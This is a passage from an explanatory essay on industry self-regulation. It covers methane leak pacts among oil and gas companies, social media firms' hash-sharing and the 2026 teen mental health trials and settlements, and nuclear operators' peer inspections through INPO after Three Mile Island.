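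Most governments haven't gone nearly as far. The IEA estimates that the policies now in place would cut methane from oil and gas by only about 20% by 2030. The European Union plans to require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a methane standard from 2030, which would give foreign producers a commercial reason to comply.

The United States, by contrast, has relaxed its methane policy. Regulators have extended deadlines for methane rules until January 2027, and Congress has delayed a charge on wasted methane until 2034. Gas Outlook reports that in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that lets producers continue routine flaring. If companies made their commitments mainly to satisfy governments, those operating in America should now be doing less about leaks. If they keep reducing leaks, the value of the gas, pressure from foreign buyers or their own convictions would be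 a better explanation.

### Why companies agree on leaks and not on sales

None of these joint commitments limits how much coal, oil or gas the companies sell. Yet in studies published between 1982 and 2005, ExxonMobil's scientists estimated how much carbon people could still release while keeping warming to about 2°C. Their figures imply a budget of 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100; the range in more recent research is 442 to 651 billion. Supran and colleagues found no sign that the company had told investors or the public about this constraint, which could leave some of its reserves worthless.

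A gas company's managers have reason to treat the two hazards differently. Suppose the company sells $1 billion of gas a year and loses another $10 million of gas through leaks. If it can seal the leaks for $8 million a year, it comes out $2 million ahead. A pact to cut sales by a tenth would cost it $100 million a year in revenue at current prices, and a rival outside the pact could take its customers. Its managers could believe everything climate scientists say and still want to seal the leaks but not join the pact.

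Competition law is also an obstacle to companies that want to limit sales together. If all of them sold less, prices would rise and make up for some or perhaps all of the lost revenue, so competition authorities would treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its members said they were protecting the climate. The lack of a joint limit therefore doesn't prove that the companies oppose one, and an effective limit would probably need a government to set it or at least permit it.

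That defence is weaker for companies that have also opposed government limits, because a firm that can't lawfully agree with its rivals to sell less can still support a legal limit that applies to all of them. The Global Climate Coalition's members had lobbied against such limits. The utilities in Climate Challenge had no comparable excuse, since they could have accepted a common standard for emissions per unit of electricity without agreeing to sell less of it. They preferred commitments that each company wrote for itself.

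Fossil fuel companies acknowledged climate change, but this did not lead to substantive self-regulation of the main hazard, which was their own product. Cost explains what they chose to work on better than their beliefs about climate change do.

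## Which harms do social media companies tackle together, and which do they dispute?

Social media companies share tools for finding terrorist propaganda and images of child sexual abuse, which no large platform defends. They dispute the claim that their apps make teenagers anxious, depressed or unable to stop scrolling. The same companies do both, so their wealth or ability to organise can't explain the difference. Similarly, oil and gas companies have made joint commitments about methane leaks but none about how much fuel they sell.

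### Finding images that someone has already identified

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a company can recognise a known abuse image without storing a copy of it. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole code. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, can match a picture despite small changes. It converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The result is a list of numbers that is nearly the same for a resized copy as for the original. The company counts two pictures as a match if their lists differ by less than a set amount. Raising that amount catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

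The method can't find new images, because nobody has made a hash of them yet.

In the United States, companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that also distributes hashes. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Since 2024, they must also report the sex trafficking and online enticement of children. A large platform's first knowing failure to report can cost it $850,000. The law doesn't require platforms to search for the material, however, so searching is largely voluntary.

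NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral image. We can't tell from these totals whether abuse is rising or falling, because a company that searches harder reports more.

The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023 because people who sexually exploit children online move between platforms. A man might meet a child in a game and then persuade her to move to a messaging app, so that neither company sees enough to act. Lantern lets companies share email addresses, usernames and hashes linked to violations of their rules. During the pilot, Meta used information from the file-storage company Mega to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts. Each company decides what to do with the information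 it receives.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, when European governments were pressing them to act. It now has more than 30 members, which share hashes (digital fingerprints) of terrorist videos and images. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day and blocked over 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly 300,000 got through. Users had edited the footage into more than 800 visibly different versions, which made copies harder to match.

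Companies also agree less about terrorist content than about child abuse images. An abuse image is illegal whoever posts it, but a clip of an execution could be propaganda or part of a news report. The forum's shared database at first covered mainly groups on a United Nations sanctions list, so it was little help against a lone white supremacist. Since 2022, European law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

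### When searching becomes expensive

Companies lose almost no revenue by deleting abuse images, and possessing them is a crime. They may cooperate for these reasons as much as from a shared belief in the hazard. Encrypted messaging helps to separate these explanations, because companies would have to change the product to search it for such images.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company can't compare the pictures in it with a list on its servers. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos on users' devices before they were uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan the next year after security researchers objected. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Facebook made about 17.8 million. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default that December, although child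 protection groups warned that this would keep it from seeing abuse.

Both companies had serious reasons. A government could order a company to scan for political material with the same system, and encryption protects children as well as adults. Both companies still accepted that abuse images cause harm, but they did less about them where searching conflicted with a feature they valued.

A company can also acknowledge a hazard and still fail to control it. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, as KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports.

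### What the companies' own research found

The dispute over teenagers' mental health became a national political issue in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), those reports led to the investigation behind the states' later lawsuit against Meta.

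According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. According to another, 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram.

Facebook objected that the 32% referred only to girls who already had body image problems, and that most of those girls said Instagram helped or made no difference. It added that for 11 of 12 difficulties, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram, and some of the other research involved just 40 people. These are fair objections to treating the slides as proof of harm. Teenagers can also misjudge what is making them unhappy, and the surveys had no comparison group. But 1% of Instagram's teenage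 users would still be a great many people, and Facebook had not published the figures itself.

Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a study with a better design. According to lawyers for school districts, Meta and the research firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020, and those people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The lawyers allege that Meta then ended the project and kept the result private. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, because people who knew they were in a study about quitting Facebook may have expected to feel better, but publishing the study would have let other scientists judge the method.

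Other documents concern what the company wanted from children. According to one shown to jurors in Los Angeles, the company had to attract "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". According to a second, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although users have to be 13 (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). These documents are evidence of motive, but they provide little evidence about whether Instagram makes children ill.

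### Do the apps cause the harm?

By the time the cigarette companies adopted their advertising code in 1964, scientists agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, but they have not reached that kind of agreement about social media. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the literature did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee still thought that some uses could hurt some young people, and it asked for design standards and better access to the companies' data.

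Much of the case against a large effect comes from surveys. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Such studies can show whether heavy users are less happy but not why, because unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) tested whether Facebook caused students' mental health to worsen. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). The average effect was small, and the students were using a website with no algorithmic video feed.

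Experiments point in a similar direction, but not consistently. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some of about 35,000 adult users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.041 without Instagram, and the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found no average effect distinguishable from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that social media has caused much of the rise in teenage depression, objects to combining breaks of a day or so with longer ones, because people may feel worse when they first quit.

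Recent studies that follow children over time conflict too. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester reported that heavier use didn't predict later symptoms of anxiety or depression among 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14.

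A small average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an app worsens the mental health of 50 in every 1,000 teenagers by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, about the size that Allcott and colleagues measured. A study that measures only averages would get the same result if the app had a trivial effect on everybody. Most of the studies also measure hours of use rather than particular features, so they can't show whether a late-night notification does more damage than a chat with a friend.

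A company can therefore dispute the size of this harm, and to some extent its cause, without contradicting settled science as the cigarette companies did. But like the cigarette companies, social media companies control the evidence. Outside researchers need data that the platforms hold, and a company that keeps an unfavourable result private helps keep the question open.

The companies have taken different positions. Meta disputed the cause after losing in Los Angeles, saying that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform and "not a social media site", which would exclude it from the dispute over social media. Snap has gone further by citing research that its app improves users' well-being, as NDTV's *Meta,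 Google, TikTok Must Face Schools' Addiction Claims, Says US Court* reports.

### Voluntary measures for teenagers

The companies have added protections despite their denials. In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which make teenagers' accounts private by default and restrict who can contact them. This was one company's policy, not an industry rule. In 2025 researchers from two universities and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer who has testified against the company, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta called their report misleading.

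A protection can fail even when a company introduces it as promised. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass by entering a code. According to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky, TikTok's tests found that the limit cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok also measured the limit's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, according to the documents. TikTok says the state quoted its documents selectively.

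In September 2024 the rivals Meta, Snap and TikTok began sharing hashes of graphic images and videos of suicide and self-harm through Thrive, a programme run by the nonprofit Mental Health Coalition. The companies could accept that a particular video is dangerous without accepting that an endless feed of harmless videos is dangerous too. Deleting the video also costs them very little, as it does with child abuse images.

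In February 2026 the same three companies agreed to let outside experts rate their protections for teenagers under the coalition's Safe Online Standards. The ratings could put more pressure on companies to change their designs, because parents can use them to compare apps. But a company with a poor rating doesn't have to change its feed, and the experts rely heavily on information the companies submit.

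### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

A company can also quit a voluntary code it dislikes. The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018, and 34 organisations, including Google, Meta, TikTok and Twitter, signed a stronger version in 2022. They promised, among other things, to stop advertising money from reaching people who spread disinformation and to work with fact-checkers. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it. The other signatories could not punish the company or make it return.

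Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's obligations remained, referring to the Digital Services Act. This EU law began to apply to the largest platforms that August and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor public record of its advertising and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine was for breaching the Act, not for leaving the code. The code became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, so regulators can now use it to judge whether a large platform is managing its risks.

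### The trials of 2026

American law on social media and teenagers' mental health has come mainly from the courts. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar lawsuits. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Jurors found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $6 million in total. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

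The jury had to decide only whether the companies were more likely than not to blame for harm to one woman. Its verdict doesn't settle the scientific question about millions of teenagers, though it did make the companies' denials more expensive. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

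A Kentucky school district's addiction lawsuit against Snap, YouTube, TikTok and Meta was due to go to trial in June. Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled first, and Meta followed. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026) cites an estimate that similar cases could in theory cost the industry almost $400 billion. In August, Meta faced a nearly $1 billion judgment in New Mexico, according to the privacy group EPIC, and on 18 August its trial against four states began in Oakland, California. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify.

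### A standard that depends on rivals

Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years (Meta's figure is about $18 billion) and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. Meta still denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

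The changes are stricter than anything the companies had agreed to voluntarily. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

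About 30% of the money depends on other companies. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta will pay the last $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's own daily limit drops to one hour and its night block runs from 10pm to 7am.

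Meta justifies this by citing the free rider problem, saying that when teenagers are "restricted on one app, they simply move to another". If so, a company that restrained itself alone would lose users while teenagers spent just as long on their phones. Even a company that denies the hazard would then have a reason to want a strict common rule, since it would lose less if its rivals had to comply too. A less flattering explanation is that Meta keeps $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse, and can then blame them for the looser limits.

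Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. She also thinks such settlements let states obtain restrictions that they could not enact as laws because the First Amendment protects free speech.

TikTok soon offered states a different deal, settling with Alabama for $116.2 million on 25 September, days before a trial. Alabama will get another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Novak Jones, 2026) puts the number needed at 40. Alabama's teenagers get a two-hour limit, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks, but Keller judges these changes weak compared with Meta's. Alabama therefore gains if other states accept TikTok's terms, whereas Meta's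 deal pays states to get TikTok to adopt Meta's. By early November neither TikTok nor YouTube had done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026).

The four tests of substantive self-regulation give these results for the main measures:

| Test | Sharing hashes of abuse images | Safe Online Standards ratings | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost members something? | A little | Only what each company chooses to change | Yes: payments and less time on the apps |
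| Does someone check? | Companies mostly report on themselves | Outside experts, using much of the companies' own material | An independent auditor |
| Does a breach have a consequence? | For failing to report, yes; for failing to search, no | A poor rating | Yes, a court can enforce the terms |
| Does the hazard fall? | Fewer known images circulate | No evidence yet | Too early to tell |

Meta's settlement does best on the first three tests, but it isn't self-regulation, because Meta signed it during a trial and a court enforces it. The payments are also modest for the company. They total $17 billion over ten years, which averages less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion per year. It is too early to apply the fourth test, because Meta has six months from the end of August to make the product changes. Even if teenagers then spend less time on Instagram, that won't prove their mental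 health has improved, especially if they spend the time on TikTok instead.

### Age limits

Some governments are no longer waiting for scientific agreement or for the companies to act. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. Britain was testing a ban for under-16s in March 2026, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*.

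California chose to restrict features instead. Its law AB 1709, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, lets under-16s keep their accounts but bars platforms from giving them autoplay or feeds that use their personal information to recommend posts. On 4 November, Google, Meta and TikTok each sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech and overrides parents' choices. The law would restrict Meta more than its settlement does, which only gives teenagers the option of switching to a feed without personal recommendations.

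On the day the companies sued, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (Aaro, 2026) reported that nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for stronger protections. According to The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*, Rhode Island sued TikTok on 23 November, alleging that the company knows its design harms children and keeps the design because its revenue depends on it.

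## How did nuclear operators come to police one another?

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a generator. Operators can stop the reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fuel still gives off heat and will melt unless they keep it covered with water. A plant that runs normally releases very little radiation. The main danger is a rare accident, which could spread radioactive material over a wide area and would also wreck the owner's plant. An accident therefore hurts a nuclear operator much more directly than smoking-related disease hurts a cigarette company.

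American nuclear operators inspect and grade one another's plants, then compare the grades in front of every chief executive in the industry. They began doing this only after an accident in 1979.

### What operators believed before the accident

Unlike cigarette companies, nuclear operators didn't claim it was unproven that their business could kill people. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act had capped their liability to the public after an accident, and such a cap makes sense only if an accident could be very expensive. Engineers had also studied one such accident in depth, the break of a large pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor.

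Operators and regulators doubted that a catastrophe would happen. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, examined why. It found that after years without evidence that a plant had hurt any member of the public, the belief that plants were "sufficiently safe grew into a conviction".

Witnesses repeatedly told the commission about a "mindset". An official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, used the word five times in ten minutes. He was describing an assumption that control-room operators could only improve matters in an emergency, which led engineers to concentrate on equipment. They had prepared for a huge pipe to break, which happens so fast that automatic systems have to handle it. They had paid less attention to small faults that develop slowly, when the outcome may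 depend on whether the operators understand what is happening.

By 1979, nuclear operators had acknowledged the hazard for two decades without setting up a body to inspect one another, but they were complacent about how likely harm was. So their beliefs changed that year mostly about the size and causes of the danger, rather than about whether it existed.

### Nine months in 1979

On 28 March 1979, a valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that the accident released some radiation and led to billions of dollars in damage, cleanup costs and litigation.

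The Kemeny Commission thought the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time, and nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned from it.

In its October 1979 report, the commission called for fundamental changes "above all" in the attitudes of the NRC and, to the extent that the companies it had examined were typical, of the industry. It wanted the NRC and the industry to assume that nuclear power is inherently dangerous and to keep asking whether existing safeguards were enough. It recommended strict government standards but doubted that regulations alone could make plants safe. Companies were putting so much effort into complying with complicated rules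 that they had come to equate compliance with safety. The commission said the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. By the end of 1980, every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined. Ellis (2015), a former president of INPO, attributes this partly to one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory, in the presentation *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

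Operators therefore accepted the hazard after the accident and then began to regulate themselves, but the accident changed much more than their beliefs. The public lost trust in the industry, and a presidential commission was asking for stricter rules. The editor of the American Nuclear Society's magazine conceded that the accident had "put the nuclear industry on probation", according to MIT Technology Review (2009). Utilities cancelled 97 planned reactors in all and lost billions of dollars on them, though Three Mile Island did not cause every cancellation. So much changed in nine months that we can't tell how much new beliefs about safety contributed to INPO's founding.

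Political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident and then united against the threat from unsafe operators among them. A manager who was sure his own plant was safe could still believe in that threat, because he only had to think that another company might have the next accident and that the public would blame them all.

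### Inspections and grades

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) described INPO's methods in detail, drawing partly on Rees, because the commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar organization. At the time, INPO had 26 member utilities, which ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspects each site about every two years with a team of around 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site, and another week or two reviewing its findings. Its members watch the control room crew handle simulated emergencies, and examine maintenance, training and how the staff learn from mistakes. INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't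 write its reports as checklists. Inspectors on loan also bring good ideas back to their own utilities.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Another said that comparing the plants gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

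INPO doesn't publish the grades. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, but it also prevents the public from judging whether a plant deserves its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### Why a utility can't easily quit

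A chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could quit and go on selling chemicals. A utility that left INPO could lose its insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, which means that the utilities it insures also own it. It covers damage to the plant, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL's staff may look at INPO's grades, and it charges owners of well-graded plants less. A member that leaves INPO has to notify NEIL and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. By 2011 no utility had tried, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the cover of one that did. (Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes a specialised insurer for AI developers, ideally also a mutual, and Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*,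 draw on nuclear power as well.)

The Price-Anderson Act sets out who pays when a nuclear accident harms the public. The owner of each reactor buys private insurance up to a limit. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors share the excess, up to a maximum for each reactor. For example, if a country had 100 reactors, each with $500 million of insurance, and an accident at one of them did $5.5 billion of damage, the other $5 billion would come to $50 million per reactor. A company with four reactors would pay $200 million, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. Each company therefore has a direct financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

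The same law also weakens the motive, because nobody in the industry pays for damage beyond the cap. The economist Hausman (2014) points out that limited liability gives owners too little reason of their own to prevent a catastrophe, and that plants will always need strict safety regulation.

The NRC regulates the industry, with its own inspectors and the power to fine a utility or order a plant to shut down. INPO meets the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it when a plant has serious problems. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks intervention by the NRC.

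### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of this pressure concerns Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded it to the NRC. Pate set out the history from INPO's side:

| Date | What INPO or the NRC did | What the company did |
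|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and told the chief executive | Drew up an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5 and called its standards "unacceptably low" | Reacted defensively when INPO presented its findings |
| October 1986 | INPO raised the grade to 4 | Reorganised its managers and hired six engineers from General Electric to help improve conduct in the control room |
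| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down | Asked INPO to form a panel of advisers from other utilities |
| September 1987 | INPO gave the plant a 5 again | The chief executive asked why INPO was raising problems when the company had just reorganised |
| January 1988 | INPO wrote to the board | Accepted full responsibility in a letter to the NRC |

The NRC closed the plant because operators were sleeping on shift. The General Electric engineers had reported the sleeping to the agency after telling the company's managers without result. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns, but Pate's own chronology doesn't support that. The NRC had also found problems itself, and in June 1986 it had fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors and criticised their "generally complacent attitude".

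According to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 leads to a shutdown, but in the 1980s Philadelphia Electric was still running Peach Bottom more than a year after its first 5.

After the shutdown, the company blamed its operators. It told INPO little about its internal investigation and at first refused to let INPO read the material. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and in December 1987 an INPO manager went through about seven inches of interview records. People who had worked at the plant described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running. They also described video games and fights with rubber bands and paper balls.

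Pate told the board that low standards at headquarters had caused the trouble and that the company had made scapegoats of the operators. He wrote that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. He wanted every director to have a copy, and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's other owners. Several top executives lost their jobs, and the company had a new chief executive by August (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). That summer the NRC imposed its largest civil penalty on a utility up to then (NRC, 1988).

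INPO saw the problem at Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC acted, and other utilities took the case as proof of INPO's power. But for those two years INPO pressed the company in private and achieved little that lasted. The pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it. INPO then gave the company a blunt judgment from its own peers that its senior managers were the problem, which the NRC might have found harder to do.

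Philadelphia Electric had belonged to INPO for years, but it disputed whether the operators or the people at headquarters had to change. Nothing in the letter suggests that it disputed the dangers of nuclear power. Agreement about the hazard did not settle the argument, and the company gave way only when it had little choice.

### Did the plants become safer?

INPO's own figures show a large improvement. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and now produced about 91%. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation was a sixth of what it had been. These figures measure reliability at least as much as safety. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe,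 so researchers rely on smaller events that probably correlate with it.

David and colleagues used unplanned outages. Most of these begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of the control rods, which puts great stress on equipment and can turn one malfunction into several. They followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of operation. Their totals give these averages:

| Years | Average run before an outage | Outages a year from equipment failure, all 47 plants | Outages a year from operator error, all 47 plants |
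|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26 days | 292 | 49 |
| 1980–1985 | 33 days | 179 | 25 |
| 1986–1991 | 53 days | 102 | 10 |

Outages from operator error fell by about four-fifths and those from equipment failure by about two-thirds. Better training would have that effect, and utilities had invested in it. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, and utilities had eight times as many training staff by 1989, while the number of reactors rose by only two-thirds.

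Simple counts of unplanned outages can mislead, because a plant that is already shut down for repairs can't have one. David and colleagues estimated the risk of an outage while a plant was running, adjusting for how recently it had refuelled and how long it had previously been shut down. By this measure, most of the improvement came after 1985, later than in the raw figures. It was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before Three Mile Island, while most of the others showed no significant change.

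We would expect this pattern from either INPO or the NRC. INPO took some years to build up its inspections and concentrates on poor performers. After the accident, the NRC required new control room designs and more training, and inspected plants more often. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. David and colleagues describe the improvement as following "NRC-led efforts" and don't separate the agency's influence from INPO's. Nearly all utilities joined INPO at about the same time, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with.

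Other evidence also suggests that government scrutiny mattered. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors by how long the government took to review their applications for an operating licence. Reactors whose reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events a month once they were running. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for many other factors.

Changes of ownership are another possible explanation, at least for the later years. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that hadn't changed hands and found that safety improved after the sales, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes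 and fewer serious enforcement actions. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Either way, the sales can't explain why the worst plants improved before 1991.

INPO still does better on the four tests of substantive self-regulation than anything the tobacco, oil or social media companies set up. Its recommendations cost members money, people from outside the company inspect its plants, and a bad grade raises insurance premiums. The hazard probably fell too. But INPO was never the only body working to reduce it, so the record doesn't show what operators would have done without the NRC.

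### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only an inner lining of stainless steel, less than half an inch thick, held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the fuel covered.

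The corrosion had gone on for years, and the company had missed or explained away the signs, including rust and deposits of boric acid. INPO had existed for more than two decades but had not led the company to find the hole. The NRC had missed it too, and had let the company delay an inspection of the lid by several weeks. The plant stayed closed for two years. In 2004 a U.S. Senate committee held a hearing and published a report in which government auditors urged the NRC to deal with the failings "more aggressively". The hearing record also includes INPO's principles for a strong safety culture.

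Davis-Besse shows a weakness in a system that relies on periodic visits and on a company's own account of its plant. American operators had believed since 1979 that a serious accident was possible, but the managers of Davis-Besse didn't suspect that the rust at their plant might be the start of one.

### Japan's belief in safety

Japanese utilities also had peer review as members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. The association sends teams from member companies to review one another's plants. Japanese operators had set up their own industry bodies for the same purpose.

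On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed, among other factors, a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

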